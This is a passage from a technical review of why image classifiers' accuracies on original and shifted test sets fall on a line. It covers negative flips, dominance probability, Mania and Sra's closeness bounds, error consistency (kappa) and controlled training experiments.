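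The table shows their measurements in percent. We calculated the rates for independent errors from the models' accuracies. For AlexNet, we used the accuracies from Recht and colleagues.

| Old model | New model | Negative flips | If independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152, trained again | 5.2 | 17.0 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, trained again | 6.4 | 21.1 | 0.30 |
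| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-161 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 3 | 12.3 | 0.24 |
| 16 ResNet-18s, averaged | 16 others, averaged | 1.7 | 19.2 | 0.09 |
| 16 ResNet-18s, averaged | 16 ResNet-50s, averaged | 1.6 | 16.4 | 0.10 |

The two ResNet-152 networks have the same design, training data and accuracy, and differ only in their random starting values. They still disagree on 10.4% of the pictures, so each is right where the other is wrong on about 5.2%. Most pairs in Mania and Sra's testbed have a dominance probability below 5.2%, even though they usually also differ in design and accuracy.

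A large part of the dominance therefore comes from chance in training. When Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 ResNet-18s, negative flips fell from 6.4% between two single networks to 1.7% between two such groups, while the error rate fell only from about 30% to 26%. This supports the similarity explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a shift would favour the pictures that a network got right only because of its random start. Dominance of this kind should therefore move a model off the line less than the theorem's worst case.

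Not all negative flips are borderline cases, though. Yan and colleagues found that flipped pictures tend to have higher uncertainty than others, but that uncertainty doesn't clearly separate the two groups. Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *ELODI* that flips also include the new model's high-confidence mistakes.

The largest later measurement, by Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, covers more recent designs. They took 466 random pairs from 301 ImageNet models in timm, a public library that includes convolutional networks and transformers. To find out whether one trained model could learn from another, they measured the share of pictures that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong. For teachers up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the student, this share levels off at around 2%.

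Roth and colleagues regard 2% as a lot because they compare it with guessing, which would correct a picture about 0.1% of the time when there are 1,000 classes. Mania and Sra are interested in how it compares with independent errors, so they would regard it as very little. If a teacher with 60% accuracy and a student with 80% made errors independently, the figure would be 12%, six times as much.

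Roth and colleagues' other result fits the similarity explanation less well. The pictures that only the weaker model gets right are concentrated in a few classes, which tend to be related in meaning, so a shift towards those classes could favour a particular weak model. ImageNetV2 doesn't test this because, like the original validation set, it has the same number of pictures for every class.

Comparable figures for image classifiers from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest are in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), which compares an old ResNet-18 trained on some of the classes with a new one trained on all of them. On the ImageNet classes that both had learned, the new network misclassified 9.15% of the pictures that the old one had got right, and its accuracy was 2.85 percentage points lower. The dominance probability, the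 share of pictures that the less accurate new network got right and the old one got wrong, is therefore $9.15 - 2.85 = 6.3\%$, about 34% of the rate for independent errors. The CIFAR-100 figures give a dominance probability of 6.9%, about 35% of the independent rate.

These ratios are slightly higher than those in the table, which is unsurprising because the two networks learned different sets of classes. They are weak evidence about current models, since the ResNet-18 design dates from 2015.

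*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines negative flips in six updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the flips were concentrated among the answers in which the old model had the lowest confidence, but this pattern was much weaker for coding problems. Sheng and Lu calculate the flip rate only over the items the old model got right, so their rate is higher than the dominance probability for the same pair of models.

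Cacioli (2026) warns in *Beyond the Mean* that researchers who count flips from single runs can mistake a language model's random variation for real change. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same picture, so the corresponding variation comes from training. Yan and colleagues' retrained networks show how large this variation can be.

### How close the test sets are

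Closeness compares how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs in the two test sets. The 66 models form 45,760 groups of three, with six events for each group, or 274,560 events. Mania and Sra plotted the share of ImageNetV2 pictures in each event against its share of ImageNet pictures, and found two straight lines that enclose all the points. The lines have slopes of 0.69 and 1.38 and cross the vertical axis at −0.005 and 0.008, which gives the parameters (0.31, 0.38, 0.005, 0.008).

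Most events changed much less than this. A narrower band, with parameters (0, 0.25, 0.005, 0.005), contains 95% of them.

The wider band also limits dominance on ImageNetV2. A third model splits the pictures where A beats B into two events, and the allowance of 0.008 is added once for each, so a dominance probability of 0.05 on ImageNet can become at most $1.38 \times 0.05 + 0.016 = 0.085$ on ImageNetV2.

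The CIFAR-10 test sets are much less close. The 30 models define 24,360 events, and Mania and Sra needed the parameters (0, 1.7, 0.005, 0.02) to cover them. These parameters allow an event's probability to rise to as much as 2.7 times its original value plus two percentage points. Mania and Sra point out that only events covering at most 3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures need such a large $\delta_2$. For larger events, a $\delta_2$ of 0.8 and a $\nu_2$ of 0.01 are enough.

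Chance may account for some of the spread among the rare events. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 pictures, so the measured frequency of an event with a true probability of 2% would often fall anywhere from 1.4% to 2.6%. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 pictures, which makes its estimates more than twice as precise.

With the CIFAR-10 parameters, the theorem promises very little. The original accuracies of the 30 models run from about 83.3% to 98.4%, and Corollary 1 then gives a largest residual of

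$$\frac{25}{64}\times 0.151 \times \frac{1.7}{2} + 3\times 0.02 \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. The models' accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 run from 67.9% to 95.5%, so even a flat line halfway between these values would be within 14 points of every model. The actual fit is far better than either figure. The best network, PyramidNet, is only 1.9 points from the published line.

Part of the problem is that even uniform growth of the slices counts as change under closeness. The strongest model leads the weakest by 15.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 27.6 points on CIFAR-10.1, so the slices between them grew by about 83% overall.

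### The bound compared with the measured fit

The ImageNet parameters give a more useful guarantee. Mania and Sra's models have original accuracies from 0.21 to 0.83, so Corollary 1 gives

$$\frac{25}{64}\times 0.62 \times \frac{0.31+0.38}{2} + 3\times 0.008 \approx 0.108.$$

There should therefore be a line within about 11 percentage points of every model. The straight line that Mania and Sra report on ordinary axes fits more closely than this, with a largest residual of 4.4 points.

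The guarantee also assumes that the models are exactly ordered. The measured models aren't, so a strict guarantee for the real testbed would be weaker than 11 points.

If we use the narrower band, the same formula gives 0.045, almost exactly the residual Mania and Sra measured. This is no longer a guarantee, because 5% of the events lie outside the band and any of them could involve a model far from the line. But it suggests that the full bound is loose mainly because a few unusual events set its parameters.

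It is less clear what this agreement explains, because Mania and Sra estimated closeness from the same evaluations that produced the accuracies. A model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is a sum of event probabilities, so anyone who knows those probabilities can calculate its residual without the theorem. The theorem reduces 274,560 comparisons to four numbers and shows that these are enough to keep ordered models near a line. It doesn't predict the line from anything known before the evaluation.

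A stronger test would estimate the parameters on half of the models and check whether the other half stayed within them. Mania and Sra don't report such a test, but a model they left out gives some idea of what the result might be.

### The omitted Fisher vector model

Recht and colleagues' testbed has 67 ImageNet models. Three of them use Fisher vectors, summarising a picture's features with 16, 64 and 256 clusters respectively. Mania and Sra left out the 64-cluster model, explaining that it would give the misleading impression that ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are far apart.

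This model adds 12,870 events, and 666 of them fall outside the band that contained all the others. Most of these 666 are rare events close to the edge, but 195 form three clusters far from the rest. Mania and Sra don't know why these probabilities change so much. Any two of the 67 models appear together in 65 groups of three, and 195 is three times 65, so the clusters could all come from the omitted model's relationship with one other model, perhaps another Fisher vector model. Mania and Sra don't suggest this explanation themselves.

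They disclose the omission in an appendix and give two reasons why it does little harm. The model doesn't have unusually large dominance probabilities, and the proof can tolerate some events outside the band.

Both reasons are fair, but the case still weakens closeness as an explanation. Adding a single model made the fitted parameters invalid, yet all 67 models lie near the line, including the one that breaks the condition. This is possible because a residual depends on a weighted sum of the six event probabilities, in which large changes can cancel out, whereas closeness limits each probability separately.

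### Why a curve or two straight pieces fit better

On the probit scale, the ImageNet models are even closer to a line than they are on ordinary axes. Mania and Sra compared three ways of fitting the 66 models:

| Fit | $R^2$ | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 0.988 | 0.044 |
| One line on the probit scale | 0.998 | 0.010 |
| Two straight pieces | 0.997 | not reported |

The probit residual is one point, about a tenth of what Corollary 1 allows, so similarity and closeness alone, as the theorem uses them, don't explain most of the precision. Recht and colleagues' skill-and-difficulty model predicts an exact probit line, but it assumes that difficulties are normally distributed. Mania and Sra propose an explanation that doesn't require this assumption.

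Their idea is that the models lie near the lower edge of the region that the theorem allows. If we take the narrower band, ignore its small allowances and assume that the models are ordered, every slice keeps its weight or grows by up to 25%. A model B in the middle is then on the lower edge, as far as possible below the line between the weakest and strongest models, if the slice below it doesn't grow and the slice above it grows by the full 25%.

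This edge lies $0.25\,bc/(b+c)$ below the line, where $b$ and $c$ are B's distances in original accuracy from the weakest and strongest models. The edge meets the line at both ends and curves furthest below it in the middle. For a model with an original accuracy of 52%, halfway between 21% and 83%, the edge is 3.9 points below the line. A probit line through the measured accuracies of the 256-cluster Fisher vector model and PNASNet, extended down to 21%, is about 4 points below at 52%. Mania and Sra conclude that the probit fit may be good only because the models happen to lie close to this edge.

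The argument also explains the two straight pieces. If B is exactly on the edge, the slices below it haven't grown on average. Since none of them can have shrunk, none can have grown either, so all the models below B lie on a line with a slope of 1. Similarly, every slice above B must have grown by the full 25%, so the stronger models lie on a line with a slope of 1.25. The slopes calculated earlier from Recht and colleagues' accuracies rise from 0.93 to 1.13, so the real models follow this pattern only roughly.

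The nearly equal $R^2$ values are weak evidence for preferring this explanation. A probit line has two adjustable parameters, while two connected straight pieces have three, plus a choice of where they meet. Mania and Sra placed the bend at the sixth least accurate model, so the lower piece depends on only a few classifiers. To tell a bend from a smooth curve, we would need many more models with original accuracies between about 20% and 60%.

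Even if the models lie near the edge, the theorem doesn't explain why. It would allow the easier slices to grow more and the harder ones less, in which case the points would curve above the line. The direction of the curve depends on the shift.

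## Error consistency: measuring shared mistakes beyond chance

Model similarity and dominance probability both depend on the models' accuracy, so we need another measure to compare pairs of models with different accuracies. The usual one is *error consistency* (κ), which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree.

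### From agreement to κ

We first mark every answer as right or wrong. The *observed agreement*, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of pictures on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, so it is the same as model similarity. If two classifiers with accuracies $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ made independent errors, they would agree on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \alpha_A\alpha_B + (1-\alpha_A)(1-\alpha_B)$$

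of the pictures. This is the *expected agreement*, and κ compares the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A κ of 1 means that the classifiers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than that.

Suppose model A is right on 70% of the pictures, model B on 75%, and the dominance probability is 0.05. A alone is then right on 5% of the pictures and B alone on 10%, so the models are both right or both wrong on the other 85%. Chance agreement is $0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$, and κ is $0.25/0.40 = 0.625$. Independent errors would make the models disagree on 40% of the pictures, but they disagree on 15%, which is 62.5% less.

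Correcting for chance removes most of the difference in similarity between two collections of models measured by Mania and colleagues. Mean similarity is 0.975 for their 20 automatically designed CIFAR-10 networks and 0.85 for their 66 ImageNet models, but if we put the averages into the formula, κ is about 0.6 for both.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that if a classifier copies another's results on a random share of the pictures and errs independently on the rest, with the same accuracy throughout, κ equals the copied share. A κ of 0.6 between two equally accurate networks therefore corresponds to copying on 60% of the pictures.

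### Perfectly ordered models can have a low κ

This reading is harder to apply when the accuracies differ. Two ordered models with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.8 agree on 70% of the pictures. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is only $0.20/0.50 = 0.4$. No pair with these accuracies can have a higher κ, because on at least 30% of all the pictures the stronger model must be right and the weaker one wrong. In Klein and colleagues' copying model, the same κ corresponds to copying on 40% of the pictures if the stronger model copies the weaker one, but on 62.5% if the weaker model copies the stronger one.

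We can write κ in terms of the dominance probability $D$ to see what is happening. Let $I = \alpha_A(1-\alpha_B)$ be the dominance probability that independent errors would give, with B the more accurate model. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{2(I-D)}{(\alpha_B-\alpha_A) + 2I}, \qquad \kappa_{\max} = \frac{2I}{(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)+2I},$$

where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the value for ordered models, with $D = 0$. Dividing one by the other gives $\kappa/\kappa_{\max} = 1 - D/I$. The ratio $D/I$ is the one that Yan and colleagues used for negative flips, and it shows how close a pair is to being ordered without the effect of the accuracy gap.

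The table applies these formulas to some hypothetical pairs and to two pairs of real networks that Yan and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

| Pair | Accuracies | Dominance | κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Ordered models | 0.50, 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ordered, one of them perfect | 0.80, 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.029 | 0 | 1 |
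| AlexNet and ResNet-152 | 0.565, 0.783 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-152, trained twice | 0.783, 0.783 | 0.052 | 0.69 | 1 |

AlexNet and ResNet-152 are closer to being ordered than the two ResNet-152s are, but their κ is much lower. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 whenever one classifier is perfect, yet such a pair is always ordered. Mania and Sra's theorem requires a small dominance probability, and the table shows that κ is a poor substitute for it. However, κ can help check whether the dominance probability is small only because the models are accurate.

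A high κ doesn't favour the similarity explanation over the one based on difficulty, either. Recht and colleagues' skill-and-difficulty model, which gives an exact probit line without ordered models, can also produce a high κ. For two classifiers with 50% accuracy, it gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difficulties. A variance of about 4.2 is enough for a κ of 0.6.

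### Networks and people on altered pictures

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether networks and people recognise objects in the same way. Their main tests used three sets of altered pictures. *Cue-conflict* pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Edge* pictures look like line drawings, and *silhouettes* show objects filled in with black. In all three sets, the correct answer is the category of the shape.

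Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The 16 networks were the convolutional networks then available in the PyTorch library, including AlexNet and several versions of VGG, DenseNet and ResNet. All were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the classes within each of the 16 categories and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

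The accuracies below are averages of the individual results that they list. The last column shows the highest possible κ between a person and a network with these average accuracies.

| Set | Pictures | People | Networks | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1,280 | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edges | 160 | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

On all three sets, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the edge pictures, although the two networks differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Networks from the same family had a higher κ on average, but κ was generally high between families too. Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the visual system of primates. On the cue-conflict pictures,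 its κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.711, more than twice the 0.331 between people.

The edge pictures are relevant to the accuracy trend because the models' ordering has to hold on the shifted distribution, and these pictures are very different from the ImageNet photographs the networks were trained on. For DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, the reported κ and accuracies imply a dominance probability of about 1.6% on the edge pictures, compared with 15% if their errors were independent. These two models were the most similar pair, so most pairs were further from being ordered.

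The comparison between networks and people is harder to interpret. On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ between networks and people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.080 for AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. But κ can't be much above 0.12 when accuracies differ this much, so ResNet-50 reached more than half of the maximum possible value.

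Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, make this objection in general form. If two accuracies differ by $d$, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2},$$

which is 0.12 for a difference of 60 points. Geirhos and colleagues had derived limits on κ themselves in 2020, and they noted that κ corrects for accuracy without being independent of it. The objection matters less for κ between networks, whose accuracies were usually much closer together. It can only lower κ, so it can't explain why the values between networks are so high.

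### Other training methods and designs

The 16 networks had all learned from labelled pictures, which might have been why they made the same mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 such *supervised* networks with eight *self-supervised* ones. A self-supervised network learns its features without labels, in this case by recognising altered copies of the same picture. Only a final layer, which turns the features into class predictions, learns from labels.

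On the same three sets of altered pictures, κ between a supervised and a self-supervised network was as high as κ between two networks from the same group, so labels don't seem necessary for learning features that lead to the same mistakes. But all eight self-supervised networks used the ResNet-50 design, and their final layers learned from the same ImageNet labels as the supervised networks, so the experiment doesn't rule out several other causes.

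In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to 52 models, 17 sets of altered pictures and 90 people. The models included five vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how to combine information from them, and several networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues report that most of the models systematically agreed in their errors, even when their training differed greatly.

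The 2021 study also suggests that how researchers alter the training pictures matters more than whether they use labels. Three self-supervised networks trained with SimCLR were unusually accurate on some kinds of distorted pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained supervised networks with the same cropping, colour changes and blur, these networks did equally well.

In many cases, κ between people and models was higher for models trained on 10 to 1,000 times as much data. Qian and colleagues point out that these models were also more accurate on the altered pictures. This brought their accuracy closer to people's, which raises the maximum possible κ even if the models' mistakes are no more like human ones.

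Evidence on whether transformers and convolutional networks fail on the same pictures is limited. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, tested four vision transformers and a ResNet on cue-conflict pictures and found that the transformers had a higher κ with people. But a model's κ with people doesn't show how often a transformer and a ResNet fail on the same pictures. The 2021 collection of 52 models gives some evidence that the two types share failures, but it had only five transformers.

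Tuli and colleagues also point out that κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer a classifier gives, so calling a car a truck counts the same as calling it a dog. They counted how often each classifier mistook each of the 16 categories for each of the others, which gives 240 possible kinds of error. They then measured the distance between these error distributions. By this measure, the ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were, the opposite of the result with κ.

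This is a serious problem for anyone who uses κ to argue that two classifiers recognise objects in the same way. It doesn't affect the accuracy trend, because every wrong label lowers accuracy by the same amount. Geirhos and colleagues said explicitly that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### How many pictures κ needs

A few pictures can change κ considerably. Given the accuracies Geirhos and colleagues report, a κ of 0.793 means that DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 disagreed on about 11 of the 160 edge pictures. In another sample of the same size, they could easily disagree on 5 pictures or on 18, which would give a κ of roughly 0.91 or 0.67, respectively.

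Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw many new samples from the measured pictures, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and calculate κ for each sample. The middle 95% of these values form a confidence interval. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and wider when the classifiers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of around 75%, and advise against accuracies above 90%.

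Klein and colleagues then applied the bootstrap to the 52 models from 2021. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models. But in the ranking of models by their κ with people, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours, so most of the small differences could be due to chance.

High κ between networks is less vulnerable to this problem because it appeared in many pairs and on three sets of pictures. The pairs aren't independent evidence, however, because all the networks classified the same 160 edge pictures and 160 silhouettes. Researchers who compare only networks can avoid the problem by using more pictures. People have limited time to label pictures, but a network can easily classify all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set.

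### Shared biases in the answers

Classifiers can also have a high κ because they favour the same answer. If two classifiers call every picture a clock in a test with 16 equally common categories, both are right on the clocks and wrong on everything else. Their κ is 1, although neither uses any information from the pictures. If one of them always answers "knife" instead, κ drops to −0.07.

Real networks can come close to this. In the 2020 comparison of supervised and self-supervised networks, increasing the noise in the images made ResNet-50 answer "knife" for most of them, while three of the self-supervised networks mostly answered "clock".

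Qian and colleagues suspected that such biases had inflated κ between networks, so they developed a measure unaffected by them. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs. Its internal features can be combined into a single score, the *decision variable*, which is high when those features indicate a dog and low when they indicate a cat. A bias towards "dog" moves the threshold between the two answers but leaves the scores unchanged. *Decision variable correlation* is the correlation between two networks' scores across the pictures of one category, averaged over all pairs of categories.

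Qian and colleagues calculate it by taking a network's activity just before its final layer, reducing it to 25 dimensions, and finding the direction that best separates the two categories. A picture's score is its position along this direction. They also correct for noise by splitting each network's units in half and checking how well the scores from the two halves agree. The method also works on brain recordings because it needs only internal activity.

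They applied it to 43 ImageNet networks and to recordings from two macaque monkeys, using 3,200 pictures of objects from eight categories. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. The correlation between networks was not significantly higher than the one between the monkeys. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated κ on these pictures, with an average of 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between the monkeys.

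These values are far below those from 2020, and Qian and colleagues traced much of the difference to how Geirhos and colleagues had obtained the networks' answers. Averaging ImageNet probabilities within each of the 16 categories had strongly biased the networks' answers toward certain categories on the edge pictures. Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a logistic regression, a simple classifier fitted to the networks' features. The κ values on the edge pictures then became largely consistent with their other results, and they concluded that biases from the averaging had caused the high values between networks.

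This criticism matters less for the accuracy trend than for claims about how networks process images. Fitting a new classifier to a network's features shows what those features could support, but the trend concerns the answers the original network gives. If two networks fail on the same pictures because both are biased towards answering "clock", their dominance probability is just as low as if the same pictures were hard for both.

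Averaging over 16 categories also can't explain the κ of about 0.6 on ImageNet, because Mania and colleagues used the networks' own 1,000-class answers. Other shared biases could still contribute to it. The 2020 values on altered pictures are weaker evidence, since many of the shared mistakes may have come from this averaging, which nobody uses when measuring accuracy on ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.1.

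Decision variable correlation also varies between groups of networks. Nine networks trained to resist *adversarial* changes, tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes, had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other but much lower correlations with ordinary networks. Thirteen models trained on larger or more varied data, including CLIP, were generally less similar to ImageNet-trained networks than those networks were to each other. The similarity found in older testbeds may therefore be partly due to the networks' similar training.

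### Newer vision models and language models

Recent vision models learn from huge collections of web pictures that already include blur, noise and compression damage, so pictures altered in these ways are a weaker test for them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths and tested 58 vision models, from older ResNets to large transformers, and 19 people.

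The best models matched or exceeded the best people in accuracy, but κ between people and models ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. The similarity explanation depends on whether the newer models still share mistakes with each other, which these values don't measure.

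Models with similar accuracies on ImageNet-C, an older set of ImageNet pictures with artificial blur, noise and other damage, differed widely in accuracy on LAION-C. Training on LAION-C's distortions raised one large transformer's accuracy on the mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6% and lowered its accuracy on undistorted pictures from 99.8% to 99.2%. When models are this close to perfect on undistorted pictures, that accuracy is of little use for predicting their accuracy on such a shift.

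Klein and colleagues describe a version of κ that Goel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to measure shared errors in language models. It compares the answers themselves, so two models that choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question no longer count as agreeing. It also adjusts the expected agreement for the models' accuracies. Measuring shared errors this way doesn't test the accuracy trend, which requires a second, shifted test set.

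## Training experiments: what makes classifiers err on the same images

Mania and Sra proved that similar models must lie near a line if the shift is small, but they didn't know why models are similar, and asked whether the cause is the training data, the kinds of model that people train, or something else. Comparing finished models can't answer this, because two public networks usually differ in design, training settings and data at once. Researchers have to change only one of these and count how many mistakes the networks still share.

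### Changing one part of the training at a time

Meding and colleagues (2021, published 2022) ran the most controlled of these experiments in *Trivial or Impossible*. They trained variants of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, each differing from the base network in one respect. Error consistency (κ) between the networks stayed near 0.7 whatever they changed.

Yan and colleagues measured a κ of about 0.70 between two ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting values, which is about the same as Meding and colleagues found. The changes that Meding and colleagues made therefore seem to have added little to the disagreement that randomness in training already produces.

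Meding and colleagues also found that all 13 of their networks were right on the same 48.2% of images in the ImageNet validation set and wrong on the same 14.3%. If 13 networks with 70% accuracy made independent errors, they would all be right on about 1% of the images and almost never all be wrong.

They then compared eleven very different models, including vision transformers, recurrent networks and networks trained with few or no labels. Here they called a picture "trivial" if at most one model got it wrong and "impossible" if at most one got it right. 46.0% of the pictures were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. They report that not all of the impossible pictures had wrong labels.

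These figures look almost the same as those for the ResNet-18 variants, but the rule here is looser because it allows one exception, so the share on which all eleven models agreed must be smaller. The two groups also depend on which models are in the collection, since a picture stops being "impossible" once someone adds a model that classifies it correctly. Both groups were much smaller in the 66-model collection that Mania and colleagues studied in 2019.

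### Removing the trivial and impossible pictures

Only the 42.5% of pictures that were neither trivial nor impossible can account for most of the differences between the eleven models. When Meding and colleagues calculated κ on these pictures alone, it fell, in many cases to near zero. They concluded that the trivial and impossible pictures had been hiding pronounced differences between the models.

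A κ of zero on the images where models disagree could be a problem for the similarity explanation, because it seems to mean that the models' answers on those images are unrelated. If a better model gets right nearly everything a worse one does, that should be true of these images too.

But removing pictures on which the networks agree lowers κ even if no network's answers change, because the same disagreements are then spread over fewer pictures. If the 13 ResNet-18 variants have an accuracy of 70% and a κ of 0.7, two networks disagree on 12.6% of all pictures. All of these disagreements lie within the 37.5% of pictures on which the 13 networks aren't unanimous, so two networks disagree on about 34% of those. Their accuracy on these pictures is 58%, which gives a κ of only 0.31.

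The looser rule for the eleven models has a stronger effect. It keeps only pictures that at least two models get right and at least two get wrong. With two right and nine wrong, 18 of the 55 pairs of models disagree, and with five right and six wrong, 30 do. The average disagreement on the remaining pictures therefore has to be between 33% and 55%. If each model is right on half of these pictures, the average κ has to be between −0.09 and 0.35, whatever the models are like.

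Perfectly ordered models would also produce many κ values of zero. Suppose eleven models are perfectly ordered and all have different accuracies. At least two models are right on each remaining picture, so the two strongest are right on all of them, while the two weakest are wrong on all of them. κ is zero for any pair in which exactly one model is always right or exactly one is always wrong, so it is exactly zero for 32 of the 55 pairs. It is undefined for two more. We therefore can't tell from a κ near zero on the contested pictures whether the models' errors are nested or unrelated.

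We can estimate how much of the fall selection produces in a less extreme case. Suppose each picture has its own probability of a correct answer, which is the same for all eleven models, and the models' answers are otherwise independent. Let these probabilities follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/3, so that most pictures are either very easy or very hard. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\tfrac13+\tfrac13+1} = 0.6.$$

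The all-but-one rule removes 62% of these pictures, slightly more than the 57.5% that Meding and colleagues found, and κ is 0.11 on the rest. These models rank difficulty the same way by construction, but the removal experiment makes them look almost unrelated.

Part of this fall is genuine, because the remaining pictures are more similar in difficulty, which lowers agreement between models. If we used one group of eleven models to select which pictures to remove and then measured κ between other models, κ would fall from 0.6 to 0.24. The further drop to 0.11 occurs because the same models' answers are used both to select the pictures and to measure agreement.

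Meding and colleagues' experiment still supports the more modest conclusion that a few large blocks of easy and hard pictures account for much of the agreement between networks. A better test of whether the remaining, contested pictures also have a common order of difficulty would select them with one set of models and measure dominance in another. If the models followed such an order, the dominance probability on these pictures would be zero, but κ would not.

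### Low dominance without nested errors

The experiment also affects how we should read the low dominance probabilities that Mania and Sra measured. Suppose two models are both right on the 46.0% of pictures that are trivial and both wrong on the 11.5% that are impossible. On the other 42.5%, each is right half the time, independently of the other. The probability that one particular model is right and the other wrong is

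$$0.425 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.106.$$

Both models are 67% accurate, so independent errors would give a dominance probability of 0.22. Agreement on the two large blocks halves this figure and raises κ to 0.52, even though the models' errors on the contested images aren't nested at all.

The dominance probability also falls as the accuracy gap grows, as it did for Mania and Sra's models. It drops to 0.064 if the stronger model is right on 70% of the contested pictures instead of 50%, and to 0.021 if it is right on 90%. The models still answer independently on these pictures, so this pattern doesn't show nesting either.

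Real networks are more similar to each other than the classifiers in this example, since Mania and Sra's dominance probabilities were all below 0.09. In the ResNet-18 calculation above, κ was also still 0.31 on the contested pictures. Some common order therefore probably remains on those pictures, but it is weaker than the overall figures suggest.

Models that share only the two blocks can still follow an exact line. Let $m$ be a model's accuracy on the contested pictures. Its original accuracy is then $\alpha = 0.46 + 0.425\,m$. Suppose the shift reduces the share of trivial pictures to 35% and increases the share of contested ones to 50%, but leaves each model's $m$ unchanged. The shifted accuracy is

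$$\alpha' = 0.35 + 0.5\,m = 0.35 + \frac{0.5}{0.425}\,(\alpha - 0.46),$$

so all the models lie on a line with a slope of 1.18. This requires a particular kind of shift, because Q mustn't contain more of the contested pictures that suit one model than of those that suit another.

### Different training methods at the same accuracy

Meding and colleagues' ResNet-18 variants each differed in only one respect. To study networks that differ more, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected or trained 82 models and compared them with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Their main analysis used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, to limit the effect of accuracy differences on the comparison.

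They measured the share of pictures on which exactly one of two models is right, which equals 1 minus model similarity. The table shows their average result in each category. The κ values follow from these averages and the models' accuracies.

| Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Models | Average disagreement | Range | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 | 8.5% | – | 0.76 |
| Training settings | 26 | 9.5% | 8.5–11.3% | 0.74 |
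| Architecture | 17 | 11.7% | 10.3–14.7% | 0.67 |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.6% | 12.5–12.8% | 0.66 |
| Training data | 4 | 18.4% | 12.5–23.0% | 0.49 |

If errors were independent, the disagreement would be about 36%. Changing the architecture raised the observed disagreement by only about three points over retraining the same network. A vision transformer, the design furthest from a ResNet, had the largest disagreement in that row, at 14.7%.

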